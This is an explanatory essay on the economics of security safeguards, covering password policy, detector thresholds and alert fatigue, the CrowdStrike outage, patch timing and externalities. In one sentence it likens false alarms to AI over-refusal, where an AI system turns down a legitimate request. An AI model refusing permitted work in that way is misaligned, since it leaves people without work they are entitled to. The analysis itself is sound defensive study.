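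NIST also forbids rules that require a mixture of character types, but in return it requires at least 15 characters when a password is a user's only protection. Zhang and colleagues suggested a similar exchange in 2010, in which users would put more effort into one strong password and then keep it.

Many organisations kept requiring regular password changes after the advice changed. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security stopped recommending them in 2020. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, surveyed people at German companies three times after that, and 45% of participants in 2023 said their companies still required them. The researchers recruited participants through the Office's newsletter, so the share may well be higher among companies that pay less attention to its advice.

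### Measuring friction

The password rule lasted so long partly because few people had measured its costs. Murray and Malone (2019), in *Costs and benefits of authentication advice*, collected 276 pieces of advice from 21 sources, grouped them into 79 statements and listed the costs of each. They found 212 costs, of which 72% were human effort. Users bore more of them than organisations did, and regular password changes brought several recurring costs for minor protection. These counts show who bears the costs but not how large they are, because a yearly nuisance and a daily one each count as one recurring cost.

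Some friction is easy to measure. Murray and Malone cite an earlier study in which a limit of three wrong guesses locked out 31% of legitimate users and a limit of ten locked out 10%. In the North Carolina results, an attacker who knew an old password got into 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. A looser limit would therefore lock out far fewer legitimate users and help this kind of attacker only a little.

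Youssef (2025), in *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation*, tried to combine friction and risk in one score:

SFQ = w₁L + w₂F + w₃P + w₄H + w₅(1 − R)

L is the delay at sign-in, F the rate of failed sign-ins, P the number of extra prompts per user, H the number of help-desk tickets and R the residual risk. Each is rescaled from 0 to 1, and the weights are equal by default. A higher score is meant to be worse.

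The printed formula has the wrong sign on risk. It adds 1 − R, so a policy that reduces risk gets a worse score, although the paper says it gets a better one. Passwords alone get the best score, 0.326, and a combination of several safeguards gets the worst, 0.538. If R falls from 1 to 0 between those two policies, the risk term accounts for 0.20 of the 0.212 gap, and correcting the sign would put the combination ahead.

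The data are also mostly synthetic. Youssef simulated 1,200 users over 12 weeks, using estimates of each safeguard's effectiveness from official guidance, vendors' reports and expert opinion. As in the simulation of the MGM attack, the narrow confidence intervals reflect only the random draws. Youssef also reports a real 12-week trial of passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on a device. Help-desk tickets fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users a week. But the starting figure and the 98% success rate for passwords are identical to those in the simulation, so it is unclear whether anyone measured either in the trial.

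Equal weights are also hard to justify, because they make the longest sign-in delay as bad as the highest risk of a break-in. Converting each part into money avoids this problem. Herley puts the cost of a staff-assisted password reset at $10. If each ticket costs that much and the fall in tickets is real, passkeys would save about $63 per user a year. A firm could compare that saving, unlike a score of 0.482, with the price of introducing passkeys.

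## When do false alarms outweigh the attacks caught?

Detectors create friction for security staff too, because staff have to check the alarms. A detector is any safeguard that sorts events into suspicious and harmless, such as a fraud filter or an intrusion detection system, which watches a network for signs of a break-in. Even a detector that classifies almost every event correctly can raise a hundred false alarms for every real one.

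### Why rare attacks are hard to detect cheaply

Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events in a month, and 10 of them are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. On average it raises 9.9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify more events correctly (99.999%, compared with 99.9%).

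If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, at $60 an hour, the false alarms cost $20,000 a month. The detector pays for itself only if catching an attack saves more than about $2,000. If attacks were ten times as common, there would be 99 true alarms for the same number of false ones, and each attack caught would need to save only about $200.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small network with a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 log records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If the detector flags all of these records and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about two-thirds of its alarms are real, but that share falls to about 2% if it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000.

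The detection rate matters much less than the false positive rate. At the lower false positive rate, 58% of alarms are still real even when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for his network, though a few came close to the rate it needed. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would record more harmless activity without a matching rise in attacks.

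### The best threshold

Many detectors can be set to flag events on weaker or stronger evidence. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, meaning the extra loss when the firm misses an attack it could have caught. Flagging an event risks the first cost and letting it through risks the second, so the firm should flag it when

P(attack | evidence) × C_FN > P(harmless | evidence) × C_FP

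Dividing both sides by C_FN and by the probability that the event is harmless gives the odds of an attack at which flagging pays:

P(attack | evidence) ÷ P(harmless | evidence) > C_FP ÷ C_FN

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left equal the odds before anyone saw the evidence, multiplied by the evidence ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a harmless event. The odds beforehand are the number of harmful events divided by the number of harmless ones. Moving them to the other side gives the rule:

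evidence ratio > (C_FP ÷ C_FN) × (harmless events ÷ harmful events)

With 10 attacks in a million events, a false positive that costs $20 and a missed attack that costs $20,000, the threshold is 0.001 × 99,999, or about 100. Suppose half of all attacks but only 0.5% of honest sign-ins come from a new country. That clue has a ratio of 100, so it is borderline. If 80% of attacks and 8% of honest sign-ins come from a new device, the two clues together have a ratio of 1,000 if they are independent, but a lower one if honest travellers often borrow computers.

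| Change from the starting case | Evidence ratio needed | Chance of attack at which flagging pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.1% |
| Attacks ten times as common | 10 | 0.1% |
| Attacks ten times as rare | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| False positive costs $200 | 1,000 | 1% |
| False positive costs $2 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Missed attack costs $200,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Missed attack costs $2,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

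An alarm from the detector in the first example has an evidence ratio of 990 (99% divided by 0.1%). This is well above 100 but just below 1,000, so the detector stops paying for itself when a missed attack costs about $2,000.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, put the same tradeoff into a formula for the expected cost per event, measured in units of one false alarm:

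(1 − p)α + Cpβ

Here p is the base rate, α the false positive rate, β the share of intrusions missed and C the cost of a missed intrusion divided by the cost of a false alarm (C_FN ÷ C_FP). They applied the formula to a detector with five settings, similar to one from a 1998 US military test, and assumed that C was 500. The quietest setting caught 60% of intrusions and flagged 2 in 100,000 harmless sessions, while the most sensitive caught 72% and flagged 15 in 100,000. If fewer than about 1 session in 15 million is an intrusion, the firm should ignore the alarms. Above that rate, the quietest setting is best up to one intrusion per million sessions, and the most sensitive is best once there are more than five per million. If more than about 1 session in 140 is an intrusion, the firm should treat every session as one.

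At the 1998 test's rate of 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, Ulvila and Gaffney judged the most sensitive setting best, even though only about a quarter of its alarms would have been real. Axelsson would have considered that unworkable. Based on studies of power stations and factories, he thought most operators would lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false. Ulvila and Gaffney assumed that someone responds to every alarm immediately and effectively, and their setting is right only if staff keep doing that.

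### What happens after a false alarm

The cost of a false positive depends on the response. A firm might record the event, ask the user for a second proof of identity, have an analyst investigate or lock the account. Stronger responses usually cost more when the alarm is false, but weak ones may do little to stop a real attack. The figures below are illustrative and use the same base rate as before.

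| Response | Cost per false positive | Loss avoided per attack caught | Evidence ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in a log | $0.01 | $200 | 5 |
| Retry with a second proof (20 seconds) | $0.33 | $15,000 | 2 |
| Check by an analyst | $20 | $20,000 | 100 |
| Locked account | $100 | $20,000 | 500 |

The retry stops most attacks and costs honest users little, so the firm can require it on weak evidence. This assumes that every honest user can complete the retry. If 1% cannot, and each of them loses $100 of working time, the average cost rises to $1.33 and the required evidence ratio rises to about 9.

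Cheap recovery from false alarms can therefore justify a detector that flags events on weaker evidence. If users could unlock their own accounts in two minutes, a false lockout would cost $2 instead of $100, and the evidence ratio needed would fall from 500 to 10. The firm would lock out more honest users but also catch more attacks. The recovery method has to resist attackers too, or a thief could use it to undo the lock. The same reasoning applies to over-refusal, where an AI system turns down a legitimate request.

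### Screening in two stages

A firm can also reduce false alarms by adding a second check. The first check uses few resources and covers every event, flagging anything mildly suspicious. The second uses more and covers only the flagged events. Some safeguards for AI coding agents work this way.

Suppose a second check follows the detector in the first example. It costs 5 cents an event, recognises 95% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly passes on 2% of the false alarms. Running it on every event would cost $50,000, but running it only on the 1,010 events the detector flags costs about $50. Staff then receive about 9 true alarms and 20 false ones, so nearly a third of their alarms are real, up from 1%.

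The second stage saves $19,600 of staff time but misses half an attack a month on average. If a missed attack costs $20,000, the average loss is about $10,000, so the second stage is worth having. If a missed attack costs more than about $39,500, the firm would do better to have staff check all 1,010 alarms.

Like other overlapping safeguards, a second check adds less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. Ulvila and Gaffney considered two independent detectors with the same five settings. They found it best to respond if either raised an alarm, unless there was less than about one intrusion per 4 million sessions, in which case it was best to respond only if both did. At the base rate in the 1998 test, responding to either cut the expected cost by more than two-thirds compared with a single detector. A second detector can therefore be more useful for catching attacks the first one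 missed than for filtering out its false alarms.

A second stage can also rank alarms so that staff check the most suspicious first. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each mean nothing, but all three on one computer within a day suggest an infection. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested such rankings on eight sets of alerts. The best combination placed a random true alert above a random false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by each alert's severity label. Most of the data came from test networks, and the attack on the one real company was simulated, so performance elsewhere may be worse. At 92%, a true alert would on average rank below 8% of the false ones, or 800 of every 10,000.

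### How many alarms staff face

The most detailed public measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million alerts from its network monitor between 2018 and 2022. Late in that period, the monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks and 49% from harmless activity that the monitor had correctly matched to a rule, and the researchers could not explain the rest. Even the 0.01% figure overstates how common successful attacks were, because one intrusion caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts attributed to them.

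Software handled 45% of the alerts automatically, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had worked eight hours every day and done nothing else, they could have spent 19 seconds on each alert. They did not need to read them all, since about 2.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts in the later period only reported logging failures. The centre's network is unusually open, so other organisations may see a different mix. But the count covers only one source of alerts. At the company that Uetz and colleagues studied, one of several security tools raised 15,060 alerts in a week.

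*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) distinguishes false alarms from "benign triggers", which are correct alarms about activity the organisation has good reason to allow, such as a scan by its own security testers. According to Yang and colleagues, the 20 security staff interviewed for that study generally thought most so-called false positives were benign triggers. This may explain why staff in a 2019 interview study complained about the number of alerts but not about false positives. A detector that recognises scans more accurately will still flag the testers' scan unless someone configures it to allow that scan.

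The effect of false alarms on people's judgement is less clear. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, gave volunteers at a university 50 simulated alarms about sign-ins from two distant places. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The second group took 40% longer. Its median member passed on alarms for investigation that were real 33% of the time, compared with 80% in the first group. The median participant in both groups recognised about 85% of real attacks. The average was lower in the second group (69% against 78%), but with about 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

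The task took less than an hour, so the experiment could not show how months of false alarms affect someone. Layman and Roden also cite a 2018 study in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. The effect appeared when only about 1% of the emails were malicious, which is closer to the conditions in a real security centre.

Experienced staff seem to judge alarms fairly well when they look at them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of a security centre judged real alarms from their own workplace and were right 83% of the time, but they could rarely give a correct reason. This is weak evidence about an ordinary night shift, because the sample was small and the staff knew researchers were watching. If the result holds more widely, unchecked alarms may be a bigger problem than misjudged ones, and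 what staff know will be hard to turn into rules that filter alarms automatically.

### How ignored alarms reduce detection

An alarm prevents a loss only if someone checks it and recognises the attack. The real detection rate is therefore

detection rate × share of alarms checked × share of attacks recognised

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and treats a high rate as one sign of alert fatigue.

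Suppose the staff in the first example can check only 300 of the 1,010 alarms, choose them at random and recognise every attack they see. They catch about 3 of the 10 attacks, even though the detector has a 99% detection rate. A less sensitive detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.02% of harmless events would raise 208 alarms, so staff could check them all and catch 8 attacks.

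Checking the other 710 alarms from the first detector would cost $14,200 and catch about 7 more attacks. If each attack costs the firm $20,000, it should hire more people to check those alarms instead of buying the less sensitive detector.

Attackers can benefit from ignored alarms. Axelsson cites a 1948 warning that burglars would do well to tamper with an alarm during business hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An attacker can also set off many alarms to hide the one triggered by the real attack.

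In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an intruder got into a server at 3:42 in the morning through a database account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, but an analyst did not recognise the attack and block the server until 7:11. The monitor raised 17,839 alerts that day. The early hour may explain the delay as much as the number of alerts does, since the centre discovered most attacks during working hours. Checking every alert would not have caught every attack, because 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no relevant network alert.

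Staff also silence noisy alarms by adding exclusions, which tell a detector not to flag a particular program or user. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Many may still be justified, because the harmless program that caused the false alarms is still in use. But an attacker without special privileges could exploit 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by giving a program the right name. Exclusions lasted about as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against a technique as in rules with backups, which suggests that nobody was reviewing the riskiest exclusions first.

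## When does a safeguard add more failure and upkeep than it is worth?

If nobody reviews an exclusion, the firm keeps paying for a detector that ignores whatever was excluded. Sign-in codes usually need little upkeep and cause only small losses, but one bad failure of security software installed on every computer in a company can cost more than several years of break-ins.

### The CrowdStrike outage

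CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an intrusion and blocks malware. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. A failure in the kernel can stop the whole computer, while a failure in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

New versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon program go through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small data files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour, so that customers are protected against new attacks sooner.

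CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first few data files used a wildcard for the 21st input, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the missing value. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file that required that value. The company's checking software approved the file because it was also set up to expect 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which sent it into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

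CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to BTW Media's *Delta turned the CrowdStrike outage into a recovery duty*. That was too late for computers that had already crashed, many of which restarted and crashed again. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes the fix, which was to start the computer in safe mode and delete the file. Staff had to do this by hand on each machine unless they could automate it. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 29 July.

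Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because so many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the outage disrupted about 125 of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, with direct losses averaging $44 million each. The average ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

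Parametrix, which sells insurance against such interruptions, published this estimate only five days after the outage. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, later put its own costs at $550 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown, Delta-CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025). That is nearly two-thirds of Parametrix's estimate for six airlines combined, so the total may be too low.

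Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses. Some of the rest fell on people who had never chosen Falcon. Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike, but a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025 because federal law overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025).

### What chance of an outage would cancel the benefit?

Let B be a product's yearly benefit after every cost except outages, and L the loss from one outage. The yearly chance of an outage at which the product stops being worth having is

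q* = B / L

Suppose a large company expects to lose $5 million a year to break-ins. The product prevents 30% of that loss, and its licences, friction and upkeep cost $500,000 a year, so B is $1 million. These figures are illustrative, but the outage losses below come from Parametrix and Delta.

| Loss from one outage | Break-even chance per year | Equivalent to one outage in |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million (average affected manufacturer) | 16.7% | 6 years |
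| $44 million (average affected company) | 2.3% | 44 years |
| $143 million (average airline) | 0.7% | 143 years |
| $550 million (Delta) | 0.18% | 550 years |

Falcon's record is too short to show which side of these lines it falls on. CrowdStrike launched it in 2013, and it has had one outage on this scale. One event in 13 years is consistent with a true rate from about once in 500 years to once in two or three years. A customer may also escape an outage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that more than half of the companies used CrowdStrike but only a quarter suffered disruption. If half of customers escape, the average company can tolerate outages twice as often as the table implies. This adjustment does not apply to the six airlines, because all of them were hit.

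The table also holds B constant, which understates the product's value. An airline that loses $143 million when its computers stop would probably lose at least as much if ransomware stopped them. Such a company can roughly compare the number of stoppages the product prevents with the number it causes. If ransomware would otherwise stop the airline once in 30 years and the product prevents half of those attacks, it prevents one stoppage in 60 years. It is then worth having if it causes outages less often than that, by enough to cover the licence fees.

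### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. The company also began testing every new data file inside the program that reads it. These fixes prevent the same mistake, but the next failure will probably have a different cause.

Staged release is more useful because it limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. CrowdStrike now sends each file to a small group of computers, watches for crashes and then moves on to larger groups. If the first group had held 1% of the machines that crashed in 2024, a fault caught there would have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. However, computers in later groups wait longer for protection against a new attack. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can also choose different schedules for test machines and critical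 ones, or stay on a particular version of the files. Falcon can now detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into safe mode.

*The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) requires partner security companies to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also introduced a way to remotely repair large numbers of computers that can't start.

The larger change is to move security products out of the kernel. Microsoft already required companies to sign and test their kernel drivers, but Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told Cybersecurity Dive's Geller that this was "not bulletproof". On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release of a platform that lets Windows 11 security products do more of their work as ordinary programs. Windows watches files and running programs, notifies the security product, and blocks an action when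 the product sends a block command. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that such a product can still hang, slow the computer down or apply a bad rule, but Windows has a better chance of containing the fault.

This doesn't settle whether products should leave the kernel altogether. CrowdStrike argued in 2025 that they still need kernel access because attackers operate there too. The company has an interest in the existing design, but its point is fair. If leaving the kernel reduced B by more than it reduced expected outage losses, customers would be worse off.

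### Security products as a way in

A flaw in security software can do more than crash a computer; it can let an attacker take control of it. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that attackers could not have used the 2024 fault this way, but other products have had flaws that allowed it. In 2016 the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy reported flaws in Symantec's antivirus software that an attacker could trigger by emailing a file. The victim didn't have to open the file, because the software scanned it on arrival, and on Windows some of that scanning took place in the kernel. A computer without the product would not have had this weakness.

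Remote-access products carry a similar risk, since they have to accept connections from the internet. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, the review of field studies by Woods and Seymour, reports that Coalition's policyholders with Fortinet devices open to the internet were three times as likely to file a claim. It also reports that the security-rating company BitSight found organisations running Pulse Secure software were 2.6 times as likely to suffer ransomware. Neither result proves that the products caused the difference, and the only general lesson Woods and Seymour drew about VPNs was to choose the right supplier. A firm that dropped its VPN and left remote desktop software open to the internet might be no safer.

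Each additional product also needs updates, administrator accounts and settings that work with everything else. In an IBM study cited in the same review, system complexity raised the cost of an incident more than any other factor.

### When redundancy helps

A second safeguard can cover for a first one that fails, provided they don't fail together. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss only 1%. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes by assuming that a fraction β of each detector's failures hits both at once. With p for the chance that one detector fails, the chance that both fail is then

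βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both detectors miss 1.8% of attacks. If half do, both miss 5.3%, and the second detector removes less than half of the remaining risk instead of the nine-tenths it would remove if the failures were independent.

During the outage, a spare Windows server running Falcon could crash at the same time as the server it was meant to replace, because both received the same file. Parametrix described Falcon as a protective measure that had unintentionally concentrated risk. A spare that ran different security software, or received its updates a day later, would have kept working.

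A company could therefore put half of its computers on one product and half on another. Assume that each product has a 1% yearly chance of a serious outage, that losing every computer costs $44 million, and that losing half costs $10 million because staff can shift urgent work to the other half. The expected loss is $440,000 a year with one product and about $202,000 with two, even though some kind of outage is about twice as likely with two. If losing half of the computers cost exactly half as much as losing all of them, splitting them would save nothing.

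Splitting computers between two products also gives staff two systems to maintain, and an attacker who needs only one computer can look for the half with weaker protection. Running both products on every computer avoids that problem, since one working product is enough to protect the machine, but it makes outages more likely because either product can crash it. Redundancy therefore does harm when the failure of one safeguard is enough to stop the work.

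### Protection that has lapsed

A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. *What nearly five years of claims data reveals about manufacturing cyber risk* examines the insurer Resilience's claims from manufacturers between March 2021 and February 2026. About 26% of losses traced back to multi-factor login that a company had installed but configured badly. Some companies had not enforced it on every account, and others had left ways around it. Companies with no multi-factor login accounted for 8% of losses, and software flaws for about 13%.

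The 26% figure is probably based on very few cases. Ransomware made up only 12% of claims but 90% of losses, and the most expensive attack, by the BlackCat group, got in through badly configured login protection. Resilience (2026) attributes the whole 26% to that loss in one part of its press release, but elsewhere describes it as the share for that type of failure. Either way, one more or one fewer large attack could change the ranking.

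The figures suggest that many companies have more to gain from checking the protection they own than from buying another product. The comparison with 8% doesn't mean that badly configured protection is worse than none. If, for example, 30 of every 100 manufacturers had configured it badly and 4 had none, the average loss per company would be more than twice as high among those with none.

For example, the 15-second sign-in check at the 200-person firm costs $26,000 a year and removes $40,000 of expected loss. If new exceptions reduce that protection by a tenth each year, the check removes only about $23,600 a year after five years, which is less than it costs. A review that closed the gaps at the end of the first year would be worth $4,000 in the second year alone. Protection could decline faster than this, because attackers look for unprotected accounts.

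Misplaced trust in a safeguard makes the loss larger. A firm that believes every account requires a second proof of identity may think it safe to leave a remote login page open to the internet. If some accounts don't require one, the firm is more exposed than if it had never added the requirement and had kept the page closed.

### The best moment to install a patch

Most upkeep involves a choice between speed and care, and patches are the clearest case. A faulty patch can break a system, but delay leaves a known flaw open. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) models this choice. After a patch is released, other people install it and report problems, so the longer it goes without complaints, the less likely it is to be faulty. Meanwhile, attackers learn to exploit the flaw, and the chance of a breach rises.

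They recommended installing the patch on the first day, *t*, when

f(t) × R + I ≤ b(t) × H

Here f(t) is the chance that the patch is faulty, R is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, I is the cost of installation, b(t) is the chance of a breach without the patch, and H is the cost of a breach. If installation costs almost nothing, the rule becomes f(t) ≤ b(t) × H/R. The administrator should therefore install the patch sooner when a breach costs more relative to a faulty patch.

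To estimate f(t), Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of flaws. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500. Three of the replacement patches were also faulty. The curve of problems seemed to flatten at 10 days and again at 30, so they suggested those as practical times to install a patch. They acknowledged that, with only 20 faulty patches, the flattening might be due to chance. Shostack, a co-author, also noted that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that work, so their impressions of patches are probably too pessimistic.

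Total expected loss is lowest when waiting one more day to patch would add as much expected breach loss as it removes in expected damage from a bad patch. Beattie and colleagues claimed that the total risk is lowest when the two risks are equal, which is not generally true. The correct rule uses the same marginal comparison that sets a security budget.

Suppose 18% of patches are faulty and half of the remaining faults come to light every 17.5 days. Recovery from a bad patch costs $5,000, and a breach costs $500,000. Waiting one day to install a patch then saves about $35 in recovery costs on average, and each later day saves less.

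| Daily chance of a breach without the patch | Expected loss per day of waiting | Best time to install |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | $10 | Day 32 |
| 0.005% | $25 | Day 9 |
| 0.02% | $100 | At once |

For the last server, the original rule would recommend waiting a week. That raises the expected loss from $900 to about $1,380.

Waiting to install a patch helps because other people install it sooner and find its faults. Beattie and colleagues admitted in a footnote that their advice to wait would become much less effective if everyone followed it. Instead of relying on others, a firm with many computers can patch a few of its own first. The firm then also learns whether the patch works with its particular software, something it can't learn from other people's experience.

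### Which flaws to fix first

Few firms can patch everything quickly, and most flaws don't justify the effort. Woods and Seymour argued against rules that require firms to patch every flaw within a fixed number of days, because attackers exploit few of them. A rule limited to severe flaws would also waste effort, since the usual severity score was a poor guide to which flaws were dangerous.

Two public tools help firms choose which flaws to fix first. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from the incident-response association FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. The catalogue is more certain, but a listing comes too late to help the first victims. EPSS can give an earlier warning, but its estimates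 are based on past attacks and may be wrong for a new kind of attacker.

EPSS gives the chance of exploitation somewhere in the world, so a firm still has to consider its own exposure. Suppose that patching a server today instead of in next month's routine round costs an extra $400, and a breach costs $500,000. If attackers exploit the flaw at all, there is a 1% chance that they break into this server within the month. Hurrying pays when

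EPSS score × 0.01 × $500,000 > $400

which means a score above 8%. For a server open to the internet with a 10% chance instead, the threshold is 0.8%. Two administrators can therefore look at the same score of 3% and rightly make different decisions. A flaw in CISA's catalogue is worth fixing at once on both servers.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 new security flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

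That share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, or more than four a day. If the share held steady while the total doubled, the number of urgent flaws roughly doubled too. The share may rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws. Spending ten minutes on each of the 100,000 flaws would take one person about nine working years, compared with 233 hours for the 1,400. Most firms use only a fraction of the affected software, but the comparison shows why sorting flaws is worth more than it used to be.

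Patching quickly has probably become more valuable for the few flaws that attackers use, but patching a randomly chosen flaw has not, because it is no more likely than before to be one of those few. If AI helps attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack sooner, the daily chance of a breach rises. In the table above, a tenfold rise from 0.002% to 0.02% moves the best time to patch from day 32 to immediately. Hurried maintainers might also release worse patches, but even if the share of faulty ones doubled to 36%, waiting for the first day would save about $70, less than the $100 it would cost.

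The 18% figure is more than twenty years old, and a modern estimate would be valuable. Better tools have also reduced the other costs in the model. Microsoft can install some Windows security updates without a restart. It says customers of its managed service install updates over 40% faster, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). Easier recovery matters as much as easier installation. If recovery from a bad patch cost $1,000 instead of $5,000, a day of waiting would save only $7, and even the least exposed server in the table should get the patch at once.

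Installing every patch everywhere at once would recreate the conditions of the CrowdStrike outage. If a firm patches a small group of machines first and waits a few hours before patching the rest, it gives up little protection and avoids most of the damage from a patch that fails immediately. The firm would still miss a fault that takes weeks to appear.

Installing patches quickly doesn't help when no patch exists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of a public ledger of flaws that Anthropic had found with AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, but the gap is large. Until a maintainer writes a patch, a firm can only reduce its exposure, for example by blocking internet access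 to a service. Manufacturers are often in the same position even when a patch exists, because they can't install it without stopping production. Resilience advises them to isolate such machines from the rest of the network and monitor them more closely.

### When to retire a safeguard

Each safeguard a firm keeps takes some time away from urgent patches. To decide whether to retire one, the firm compares the yearly cost of keeping it with the loss that would return without it, and also counts the cost of removing it.

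Suppose a firm has moved its staff to a new remote-access service and kept its old VPN as a spare. The new service has a 5% chance each year of failing for a day, which would cost $40,000 without the spare, so the VPN saves $2,000 a year on average. Patching the VPN costs $5,000 a year, and leaving it running adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a $2 million break-in, an average loss of $10,000 a year. Retiring it would therefore leave the firm $13,000 a year better off. Switching it off until someone needs it would remove most of the break-in risk, but the $5,000 upkeep would still exceed the $2,000 it saves.

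Firms seldom make this calculation, partly because it can be hard to tell from day to day whether a safeguard is preventing every attack or none. Many organisations kept forcing password changes for years after official guidance advised against it. Whoever removes a safeguard can also expect blame if an attack follows, while the hours saved are spread across people who may never notice.

A trial can supply some of the missing evidence. The firm can set a filter to record what it would have blocked instead of blocking it, and check whether other safeguards catch the same things. It can start with a few low-risk machines, as it would with a patch. But a trial that records no attacks is weak evidence about rare ones. A safeguard that stops one serious attack a year on average has a 37% chance of stopping none in a given year, so for rare threats the firm has to judge whether the attack is still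 possible and what else would stop it.

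## Why do organisations keep poor safeguards and skip good ones?

An organisation can weigh costs and benefits correctly for itself and still choose badly for everyone else, because it counts only its own costs and losses. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Anderson argued in 2001 that security tends to fail where the party able to protect a system does not suffer when it fails. His examples included the banks that could dismiss complaints about cash machines, and medical payment systems paid for by insurers, which did not protect patients' privacy when it conflicted with the insurers' wish for data. Laws on digital signatures moved the risk of forgery from the bank that built the system to the person whose signature was forged.

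### When a safeguard passes one test and fails the other

Suppose an online shop holds records on 100,000 customers. A breach would cost the shop $1 million and its customers a total of $4 million. Encrypting the records would lower the yearly chance of a breach by 3 percentage points, and an extra sign-in step would lower it by 2 points. The extra step would take each customer six minutes a year, and an hour of their time is worth $15. These figures are illustrative.

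| Yearly amount | Encrypted records | Extra sign-in step |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's spending | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Customers' time | $0 | $150,000 |
| Shop's losses prevented | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Customers' losses prevented | $120,000 | $80,000 |
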